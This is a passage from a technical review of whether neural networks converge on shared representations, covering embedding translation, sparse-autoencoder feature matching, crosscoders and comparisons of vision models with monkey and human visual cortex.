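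The retrieval results are strong evidence that these models share much more than broad topics, because a translator that got only the topic right would rarely pick the correct text out of 8,192. Picking the correct text out of millions would be harder, because many would be near-paraphrases. Agreement between vision and language models on nearest neighbours fell sharply in collections of that size.

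The translations also worked less well on unfamiliar material. Between models built on different networks, accuracy was 53 to 100 per cent on tweets, with only 800 candidates, but 1 to 60 per cent on medical records. For CLIP, accuracy was 0 to 35 per cent for translations into its space and 0 to 72 per cent for translations out of it. These tests used CLIP's text embeddings, so they do not show translation between words and pictures.

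Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several random starts and kept the best result. In one translation direction they studied closely, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero when they left out any one of cycle consistency, vector space preservation or the tuning of the training settings. Accuracy was 81 per cent with 50,000 embeddings from the source model and 1 per cent with 10,000. The common geometry is therefore present in the data but hard to find with this method.

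The results also matter for security, because someone who steals a database of embeddings might recover information about the original texts. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of 50 company emails into the space of a known model, then used an existing method to reconstruct text from them. For some pairs of models, the reconstructed text revealed information about up to 80 per cent of the emails, as judged by a language model.

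### A simpler translation that is nearly a rotation

Vec2vec is a nonlinear network, so it could in principle bend one space to fit another. Dar asked whether a linear map would do, and restricted the search to maps that are close to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Such maps preserve distances. His method has three stages:

1. Find approximate matches. Group each model's vectors into clusters and compute the similarities between cluster centres. Then search for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best. The paired centres serve as anchors for relative representations. Repeat this several times and join the results, because a single run is unreliable.
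2. Fit a first map. Pair each vector in the first space with the average of its nearest neighbours in the second, as judged by the relative representations, and compute the best rotation.
3. Refine the map. Apply it, find new neighbours in the target space, fit another rotation and move part of the way towards it. After 50 to 100 rounds, use clusters once more to correct the large-scale fit.

Dar reports that this method matches or exceeds vec2vec on the same text models, runs on an ordinary processor and needs 60,000 texts instead of 2 million. If so, the models differ by little more than a rotation. That is stronger evidence for similar geometry than a successful stitch, because Dar's method uses no labels and hardly changes any distances. A stitch is trained on the correct answers and may stretch or discard directions.

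Translating between vision and language models seems to be harder. Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, gave models pictures with three kinds of captions. Similarity scores clearly separated correct captions from unrelated ones, but hardly separated them from captions with one wrong detail, such as a blue ball instead of a red one. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained a pair of small networks on matched pictures and captions to bring the two representations together, using the nearly correct captions as negative examples. This training can reveal details that both models represent, but in different ways. Because it uses matched examples, however, its success would not show that the two models had the same geometry beforehand.

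### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next from the current state and an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues studied whether such models converge when they receive different visual input. They paired each of several frozen vision models with a six-layer predictor and trained the predictors in five simulated environments, including two mazes and tasks with rope and loose grains. Each predictor learned to forecast its vision model's next representation, and a planner then used the predictor to choose actions.

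The mutual nearest-neighbour score measured how similar the predictors were to a reference, the predictor for a small DINOv2 model. Over ten rounds of training, the score rose in most environments for the predictors based on SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches of images. The predictor based on a ResNet stayed far from the others.

The results are good evidence that learning to predict the same environment made the predictors more similar, beyond any similarity they got from the vision models, which were already somewhat alike. After the first round of training, scores between predictors were usually lower than scores between the vision models, and then they often rose. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision models during this rise. The scores did not keep rising when training continued to 50 rounds.

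The link with capability is less clear. In the simpler maze, the ResNet version completed 76 per cent of tasks. This was slightly more than the versions based on the three larger DINOv2 models, which were far more similar to the reference, so success at this task evidently did not require the common representation.

Li and colleagues also stitched predictors together after the third layer. The table gives the share of tasks in which the planner reached its goal.

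| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Without stitching, the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors always succeeded in PointMaze and scored 0.90 and 0.86 in Wall. Stitching therefore preserved most of their performance. This is a demanding test because the planner feeds each prediction back in to make the next one, so small errors can build up over five steps.

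Li and colleagues attribute the failures in Wall to the weakness of the MAE predictor. But MAE alone scored 0.56 in Wall according to their results table, or 0.66 according to their text, far above the failures' scores of 0.02 and zero. MAE's early layers must therefore contain enough information for its own later layers, but in a form that the adapters could not convert for the other two models. The positive results also call for some caution, because the adapters are small nonlinear networks, which are more flexible than the linear stitches of Bansal and colleagues. The table includes no untrained predictor to show how much the adapters can achieve by themselves.

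### High similarity without shared reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that language models can have similar representations without reasoning alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the main group of 14 models, average CKA was higher on problems that at most four models solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). The nearest-neighbour score showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584).

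Models' representations were generally more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, though one might expect the opposite if models became similar by representing the world correctly. The pattern reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and it almost disappeared for common sense. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows fewer ways to reach a correct answer. They also found that attention, which combines information from different parts of a text, was more spread out on hard problems. This could make the models' representations more alike, but the evidence is only correlational.

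Most surprisingly, Usama and Chang found that untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones were, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. They conclude that training makes models diverge from a common starting point set by their architecture.

Chance could account for much of the 0.864 CKA. Random noise gives a CKA of about d/(n + d), where d is the number of neurons per layer and n is the number of problems. On 800 problems, two unrelated layers would have a CKA of about 0.84 with 4,096 neurons each, or 0.72 with 2,048. Usama and Chang do not report calibrated CKA. The chance level is lower for trained networks than for noise, so part of the drop after training may come from that difference.

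But chance cannot explain the nearest-neighbour scores, which were 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Untrained models represent many of the same problems as similar, probably because they all receive the same texts. Even with random weights, two problems that share many words tend to produce similar activity in any of these models. Null calibration would not remove this effect, because shuffling the problems destroys all similarity between models, including the part that comes from shared inputs. Studies of convergence therefore need an untrained baseline as well as a calibrated score.

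Whether training makes models less similar also depends on the layer. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, higher than the untrained average. They report 0.917 for deep layers but only 0.274 for layers after the "decision", the point at which a simple classifier can first predict from a model's activity whether its answer will be right. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, so the claim that models agree on the input and then diverge needs confirmation.

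In another test, a classifier trained on one model's activity was right 66 per cent of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. Removing the directions that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers. Usama and Chang infer that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. But with a classifier this weak, the removal may have missed most of the relevant information. Even complete removal might not change a model's answers, because information about whether an answer is likely to be right differs from the information needed to work it out.

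The general point also has theoretical support. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun and colleagues (2025) that, in deep linear networks, similarity of representation can be completely unrelated to similarity of function.

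## Matching individual neurons and features across networks

Similarity scores that ignore rotation compare whole layers, so they can't show whether two networks have any matching neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," which they called universality. By a feature, they mean a neuron or a direction in a layer's activity that responds to one identifiable property of the input. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

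Olah and colleagues' main example is the curve detector. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Each neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. They found curve detectors in three other network designs. They also found "high-low frequency detectors", which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, and probably help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Few people would have guessed that networks need such a detector, so its recurrence is stronger evidence of convergence than that of a simple edge detector.

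Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal. It covered only a couple of low-level features in vision networks and concerned features more than circuits. They wrote that showing that circuits recur would require identifying the same features over several layers of several networks, then finding the same pattern of weights connecting those features.

### Same features, same method or same layout

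In its strong form, universality means that networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In its weak form, it means that they learn the same general principles but may carry them out quite differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda drew this distinction in a 2023 study of how small networks learn group operations, a class of mathematical operations that includes adding hours on a clock.

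A network could do clock arithmetic by representing each hour as an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and adding the angles. For five hours after eight o'clock, it would compute 240 + 150 = 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. A second network could use 150 degrees per hour. Eight becomes 1,200 degrees, the same direction as 120, and five becomes 750, the same direction as 30. The sum is 150 degrees, which is one o'clock in this network.

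The two networks use the same method and always give the same answer, but a neuron that follows the cosine of the angle in the first network has a correlation of exactly zero, over the twelve hours, with its counterpart in the second. The hours also have different neighbours. One o'clock is closest to twelve and two in the first network, but to six and eight in the second. Networks can therefore be universal in the weak sense even if neuron matching and similarity scores show little in common between them.

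Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that even if two models learn different features, the features are arranged similarly in both, up to a transformation such as a rotation. They count this as a kind of weak universality, but it concerns how features are arranged rather than the method a network uses, and the two clock networks would not meet it.

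### Pairing neurons by their activity

The usual test for shared neurons has four steps:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Correlate each neuron in network A with every neuron in network B.
3. Pair each neuron in A with the one in B that correlates with it most, or search for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
4. Compare the result with a random baseline, such as the correlations after shuffling one network's inputs.

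The baseline has to pick its best matches too, for the same reason that null calibration uses the highest score from each shuffle.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues used this approach in their 2015 study of four image networks, described earlier. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues looked for "Rosetta neurons", which are neurons in different vision models that respond to the same regions of a picture. In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence of universal neurons in language models by correlating pairs of neurons, as Lan and colleagues note.

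A high correlation between two neurons doesn't prove that they detect the same thing, because the correlation also depends on which pictures they are tested on. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies. Suppose that 1,000 pictures include 100 dogs and 20 other furry animals, and that each detector is either on or off. The fur detector is on for 120 pictures and the dog detector for 100, which gives a correlation of 0.90. If the 1,000 pictures included 300 other furry animals instead of 20, the correlation would be 0.41.

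Olah and colleagues wanted to establish what a neuron detects before comparing it with others. To test a curve detector, they generated images that excite the neuron as much as possible, drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated real pictures until the neuron stopped responding and the next one in its family started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got similar behaviour. These tests give much stronger evidence than a correlation, but they take far too long to repeat for thousands of neurons.

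Neuron matching can also miss features that two networks share. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another layer has a neuron that detects only cars, but the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. If a second network still had a car-only neuron in that next layer, both networks would represent cars there, but the car neuron would have no match in InceptionV1's layer.

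### Comparing dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such mixtures. It learns to describe a layer's activity h as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Each d is the direction of one feature, each z is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a fixed offset. The list of directions is called a dictionary. The autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths from h, and its decoder adds up the directions to rebuild h. Training reduces the error of the rebuilt activity while keeping most strengths at zero, either by penalizing large strengths or, in versions called TopK, by retaining only the k largest. A dictionary for the language model GPT-2 might have 16,384 features, of which 64 are active for any one word fragment. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

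Lan and colleagues used these dictionaries to compare language models. They ran two models on the same text, which was 22,500 to 30,000 word fragments long, and paired each feature in one dictionary with the most strongly correlated feature in the other. They dropped features that responded most to spaces or punctuation, pairs with no common word among their strongest examples, and cases where several features had the same partner. This usually left about a fifth of the pairs. They then compared the directions of the paired features, using features rather than texts as the items in the comparison.

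RSA and SVCCA, a method based on canonical correlation, can both compare sets of features from two networks. SVCCA keeps the main directions of variation in each set and measures how well linear combinations of one set correlate with linear combinations of the other. For middle layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer never scored above chance.

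SVCCA scores tolerate unequal stretching, but RSA scores do not. The results are therefore good evidence that the paired features are linearly related, but only modest evidence that their layouts are the same apart from a rotation. The results also cover only a selected fifth of the features, and Lan and colleagues chose some of the filters because those filters raised the scores.

Features are paired using few examples. In the dictionaries for Pythia-70m, a small language model, 16 of 32,768 features are active at a time, so an average feature is active on only about 15 of 30,000 text fragments. But using three times as much text gave similar results, which suggests that the small sample is not a serious problem for the overall scores.

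Lan and colleagues also tested groups of features that respond to related words. The table gives the SVCCA scores for a middle layer in each of two pairs of models.

| Group | Pythia 70m and 160m | Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters each) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.39 (not significant) |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.30 |
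| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Random pairings within the groups scored between 0.05 and 0.17. Almost all the groups are more similar than chance, but the ranking changes between the two pairs, so it is unclear which kinds of feature match best. The labels are also fairly loose. The Pythia emotion group contains only 24 features, and its two most common words are "free" and "pain". Many of these features may detect particular words rather than emotions.

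### One network, two dictionaries

All of this assumes that a dictionary reveals the features a network has. Paulo and Belrose tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the autoencoders' random starting weights.

They paired the features one-to-one to make their directions as similar as possible, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160m shared only 42 per cent of their features, and dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any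 one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable, so a sensible description does not guarantee that another run would find the same feature. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. The most similar feature in the second dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

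By contrast, the earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results to smaller dictionaries and a different kind of autoencoder. In their own tests, dictionaries shared fewer features when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. Autoencoders with a penalty on feature strengths shared more features than TopK autoencoders.

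In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature in one dictionary had a close match in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The 75 per cent average is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

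Stable and unstable features had different content:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fragments on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Removing the stable features damaged both the rebuilt activity and GPT-2's predictions of the next fragment much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after training on 10 billion fragments.

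Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of activity, just as two people might draw the boundaries between colours at different places on a colour wheel. To test whether this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and twenty lay in a common plane. Different runs almost always recovered the eighty, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

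In GPT-2, the directions of unstable features from one run also approximated those from another well. Much of this match is expected, because the directions effectively fill about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, and any two sets that large must overlap a great deal. The artificial data show that the explanation is possible, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not account for every unstable feature.

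Stability seems to reflect something real about the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the features could still have convincing descriptions. But the most stable dictionary isn't necessarily the best. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on feature strengths had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the network's activity less accurately than TopK autoencoders at a similar level of sparsity.

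### Subtracting the variation of the tool

If two dictionaries of one network share only 42 per cent of their features, a figure of 30 per cent for two different networks cannot mean that 70 per cent of their features differ. Most of the mismatch would have appeared anyway. A simple correction is

corrected share = share between networks A and B / average share between two dictionaries of the same network

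Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the dictionaries of networks A and B share 30 per cent of their features, while two dictionaries trained on A share 42 per cent and two trained on B share 38 per cent. The corrected share is 30 divided by 40, the average of the two within-network figures, or 75 per cent. This formula assumes that the autoencoder misses shared and unshared features equally often. If networks mainly share the common, stable features, which autoencoders rarely miss, the corrected figure is too high. It would be safer to find the stable features of each network first and match only those.

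Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same model, Pythia-70m, with different seeds and got an average SVCCA of only 0.376 for corresponding layers. These dictionaries had little training data, and two dictionaries for a tiny one-layer model reached 0.94, so how much differences between dictionaries lower the score depends on the model and on the quality of the dictionaries. A middling score between two models is therefore hard to interpret without also comparing dictionaries trained on the same model.

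Dictionaries that start from the same random seed may also match partly because they started out alike, which can make networks seem to agree more than they do. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that all the dictionaries in a public collection for Gemma 2 shared a seed. Lan and colleagues used this collection, including to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version.

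### Dictionaries trained on several networks at once

Training a single dictionary on several networks can avoid the need to match separate ones. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* with three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures. At each training step, they picked one model at random, turned its activity into a shared list of feature strengths, and used this list to rebuild the activity of all three.

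More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features were active about equally often in all three models. A second group was active mainly in two of the three, and few features were specific to one model. Because a feature can be active equally often in two models and still respond to different pictures in each, Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a feature was active in all three models at the same place in the same picture. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened 50 to 80 per cent of the time, and the share fell gradually for the rest.

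The shared features included colours, curves, thin wiry objects, birds against the sky, bolts, dog faces and the open jaws of animals. Some features were active only in DINOv2, such as those for lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. These fit its training, which rewards consistent representations of different crops of a picture. SigLIP had features that responded both to a thing and to written words for it, which fits its training on captions.

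Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. They report a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and how often it was active in all three models at once. Part of this correlation comes from how the two are measured, because a feature that is active more often will usually score higher on both measures.

They also found that only 23 to 38 per cent of the common features had a close match in a dictionary trained on one model alone, and inferred that joint training can reveal features that separate training misses. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest a simpler explanation, since two dictionaries trained separately on the same model may differ almost as much. Comparing two such dictionaries for each of these vision models would show how much joint training adds.

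Joint training also favours shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild several models reduces the total error more than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to counter this bias in crosscoders, a similar kind of joint dictionary. In a crosscoder, every feature has one direction for model A and another for model B. Its relative size in model A is

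R = length of direction in A / (length in A + length in B)

An R of 0.5 means that a feature contributes equally to both models, and an R of 1 means that it belongs to model A alone. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B (model A) and Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other.

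To check that the remaining features were shared, they took a direction in Llama that makes its answers more flattering and translated it into Qwen through the shared part of the dictionary. Adding the translated direction to Qwen's activity made its answers flattering in much the same way.

The reserved features included one in Qwen that controls whether its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party line, and one in Llama for claims of American superiority. In a second pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. These features seem to reflect choices about how a model should respond more than knowledge that only one model has. Llama presumably also represents the Communist Party and its positions, even if it has no comparable feature that controls whether it adopts them.

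To test whether such features were exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models, translated each feature and asked a language model to judge whether it had the same effect in both. The reserved features failed to transfer more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. But some reserved features did transfer, and in tests on artificial data the method also labelled some shared concepts as exclusive. The researchers set the share of reserved features before training, at 5 per cent in the main comparison of Llama and Qwen, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ.

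## Comparisons with recordings from visual cortex

Two artificial networks may have similar representations partly because engineers gave them related designs and overlapping data. This explanation is weaker when a network resembles the visual cortex of a monkey or a person, which developed without engineers. Comparing a network with a brain is also harder, because researchers can record only a small, noisy sample of the brain's activity.

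Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), where many cells respond to edges at particular angles. The signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where responses depend more on which object is in view.

### How researchers score a network against a brain

Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, describe the standard experiment with monkeys:

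1. Show a monkey 2,560 pictures for a tenth of a second each. Every picture has one object pasted onto a natural background.
2. Record from electrodes at 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, and average each site's activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appears.
3. Run the same pictures through the network and take the activity of one layer.
4. Using 90 per cent of the pictures, fit each site's response as a weighted sum of the layer's activity.
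5. Use these weights to predict the site's responses to the other 10 per cent, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Do this ten times, so that every picture is in the test set once.
6. Take the median correlation over all the sites in a brain region. Repeat for the other layers and report the best one.

To prevent a perfect but meaningless fit, Kubilius and colleagues compress the layer to its 1,000 main directions of variation and use only 25 combinations of them. Other groups use ridge regression, which minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for large weights.

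The recordings also limit the score. A neuron responds slightly differently each time it sees the same picture, and no model can predict that variation. Researchers therefore usually divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect model would reach. One common way to estimate the ceiling is to split the repeated showings of each picture into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. If this correlation is r, then

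ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

If the two halves correlate at 0.6, the ceiling is √(1.2/1.6), or 0.87. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.52 with the recordings then gets a corrected score of 0.52/0.87 = 0.60, so it accounts for 36 per cent of the predictable variation.

In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the best layers of an object-recognition network reached median corrected scores of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT. But the standard deviation for V4 was 0.30, and dividing by an uncertain ceiling can push a score above 1, so scores for single sites are less reliable than the medians suggest.

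The same study found that earlier layers predicted V4 better and later layers predicted IT better. How well the order of the layers matches the order of the brain regions depends partly on what a network has learned. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 usually matched a later layer than V1 did. But both regions matched the same layer when the network was untrained or had learned only to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points.

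In humans, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels that each contain many thousands of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, locates activity less precisely than fMRI but tracks it millisecond by millisecond.

In all these experiments, the map predicts brain responses from the network's activity. A network is therefore not penalized for representing things that the brain does not, and a high score means only that the network contains what is needed to predict the recorded responses.

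### Better networks, better predictions, up to a point

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared many networks of a broadly brain-like design. Networks that were better at sorting objects into categories also tended to be better at predicting the responses of individual IT sites, even though improving at categorisation does not require any information about the brain. This suggested that recognising objects is a large part of what IT does, and that solving this problem well leads to similar representations in brains and machines.

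Brain-Score turned the method into a public ranking. In the version that Kubilius and colleagues describe, a model's overall score is the average of four parts:

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| V4 | How well the model predicts responses at V4 sites |
| IT | How well the model predicts responses at IT sites |
| Behaviour | Whether the model finds the same pictures hard as people do |
| Timing | Whether the object becomes identifiable early or late for the same pictures as in a monkey's IT |

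The behavioural part used choices by 1,472 people, who saw a picture for a tenth of a second and picked one of two objects. Because people make mistakes, a network that never does can't get a perfect score. For the timing part, a simple classifier identified the object from activity at 424 IT sites every 10 milliseconds, and the researchers noted when it became as accurate as the monkey's choices.

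Kubilius and colleagues used Brain-Score to develop CORnet-S, a network with four areas named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. Three of these areas are recurrent, meaning they process their own output again. CORnet-S ranked first at the time, and among its variants, recurrence was the main predictor of a high score.

The link between models' accuracy and how well they predict neural responses did not last. In an early Brain-Score analysis, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.92 with how well models predicted IT responses, but the correlation was already weaker among the best models. Lindsey and Issa (2024) cite this weakening as a reason to look for principles other than object classification.

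Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, went further and reported a trade-off between a network's accuracy and how well it predicts IT activity. They first saw it in three sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score website, then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. The networks included older and newer designs, some trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, some without labels, and some to resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures. In all these groups, the most accurate networks predicted IT activity less well than the best of the less accurate ones.

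This describes an upper limit on the scores and doesn't imply that every gain in accuracy makes a network less like IT. One of Linsley and colleagues' examples fits a plateau better than a decline. ConvNext tiny, with 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, predicted the recordings as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9 per cent.

In the new recordings, each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but the researchers moved each picture around so that the neurons responded to one part of it at a time, which showed which parts mattered. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background. But the electrodes were in regions chosen for their response to faces, so the result may not hold for the rest of IT.

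Linsley and colleagues tested whether the networks' design or their training was the problem by training six networks to recognise objects while relying on the same parts of a picture as people do. They took these parts from a game in which players had marked the important regions of about 200,000 pictures. The six networks predicted the recordings significantly better than the best ordinary network, without the usual trade-off against accuracy.

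The design of current networks therefore doesn't prevent a closer match to IT. But the improvement came from human data, so it doesn't show networks arriving at a brain-like representation by themselves. The most accurate ordinary networks did not become more like IT, and this result is more relevant to the hypothesis that capability brings convergence.

### Size, training length and the kind of pictures

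Ready-made networks differ in design, training data and training objective all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a result. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) made controlled comparisons among 224 models. Very different designs predicted brain activity about equally well, and the variety of pictures in the training data had the most consistent effect.

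In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to vary model size, training length and image type separately. They compared the models with fMRI from eight people and MEG from four. They measured the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, averaged it over voxels, and did not divide it by a noise ceiling.

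Training raised this average from 0.03 to 0.09 for the largest model, and to 0.45 in the best voxel. Size had a consistent but small effect:

| Version | Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by about 11 per cent. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, is missing from this comparison. Its average of 0.09 would be lower than that of the smallest of the four models, unless the two averages cover different voxels. Larger models gained most in regions far from V1, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and much less in V1 and V2.

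The similarity also developed in a particular order, starting with early visual regions and ending with prefrontal ones. For each of 15 brain regions, Raugel and colleagues noted when in training the model reached half of its final score. This halfway point had a correlation of 0.91 with the region's distance from V1. The regions matched last also tended to be those that expand most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). This may mean that some visual properties take more experience to learn in any system. But many properties of the cortex change together from the back of the brain to the front, so correlations across only 15 regions can't show which of them matters.

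To test the effect of the training data, Raugel and colleagues trained one copy of the Large version on ordinary photographs, another on satellite images and a third on microscope images of cells, using 10 million images for each. All three became more similar to the brain during training, but the one trained on photographs scored highest in almost every region, including V1.

This bears on whether networks converge on reality or on human experience of it. Satellite and microscope images record the same physical world as photographs, but from views that people don't grow up with. The partial match with the brain suggests that all three kinds of image share some visual structure, while the rest of the match seems to depend on images that resemble what people see. However, satellite and microscope images are probably also less varied than photographs, and Conwell and colleagues found that variety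 mattered most. A large collection of varied pictures from an unfamiliar viewpoint, such as underwater scenes filmed from below, would help to separate the effect of familiarity from that of variety.

The findings of Raugel and colleagues and Linsley and colleagues come from different methods and do not directly contradict each other. Raugel and colleagues grew one model family on a fixed recipe and measured blood flow across the human cortex. Linsley and colleagues compared networks with many recipes by their accuracy on ImageNet and recorded from a few dozen neurons in each of three small regions. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover a single family of models, so it remains open whether other designs would show the same steady rise.

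### A small network in two species

If an untrained network matches the brain as well as a trained one, training has not improved the match, which must come from the network's design or the images. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported such a case for human V1, using a small network and RSA. The untrained version matched V1 better than the trained one when the test images were 224 pixels wide, but not at 32 pixels, the size used in training.

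*Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared the same network with recordings from macaque monkeys. The network has three convolutional layers, which scan a picture for small patterns. One version was untrained, and the others learned to sort tiny pictures into ten categories using four learning rules. These included backpropagation, the standard method, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a rule modelled on how connections between living neurons change.

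RSA scores for V1 and V2 were 0.15 to 0.30 in macaques but only 0.01 to 0.08 in humans. This gap is weak evidence of a species difference, because the macaque scores came from single neurons responding to textures and the human scores from fMRI responses to objects. The study also compared the five versions' rankings between species. Five items have only 120 possible orders, so only perfect agreement or perfect reversal could have been statistically significant. The lack of correlation for IT is therefore not evidence that the species differ.

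In August 2026 Leutenegger added a correction reporting that a software error had affected STDP and one other learning rule. In a partial re-run, STDP still scored highest for macaque V1, at 0.266 against 0.178 for the untrained network, but the rankings for V4 and IT changed and are no longer usable. A standard ResNet trained on ImageNet scored 0.25 for IT, far above the small network's 0.07 to 0.14, so the small network may be too weak to show how learning affects the match with IT. Because the study tested only one tiny design, it can't establish whether capable networks converge with brains or whether the match differs between species.

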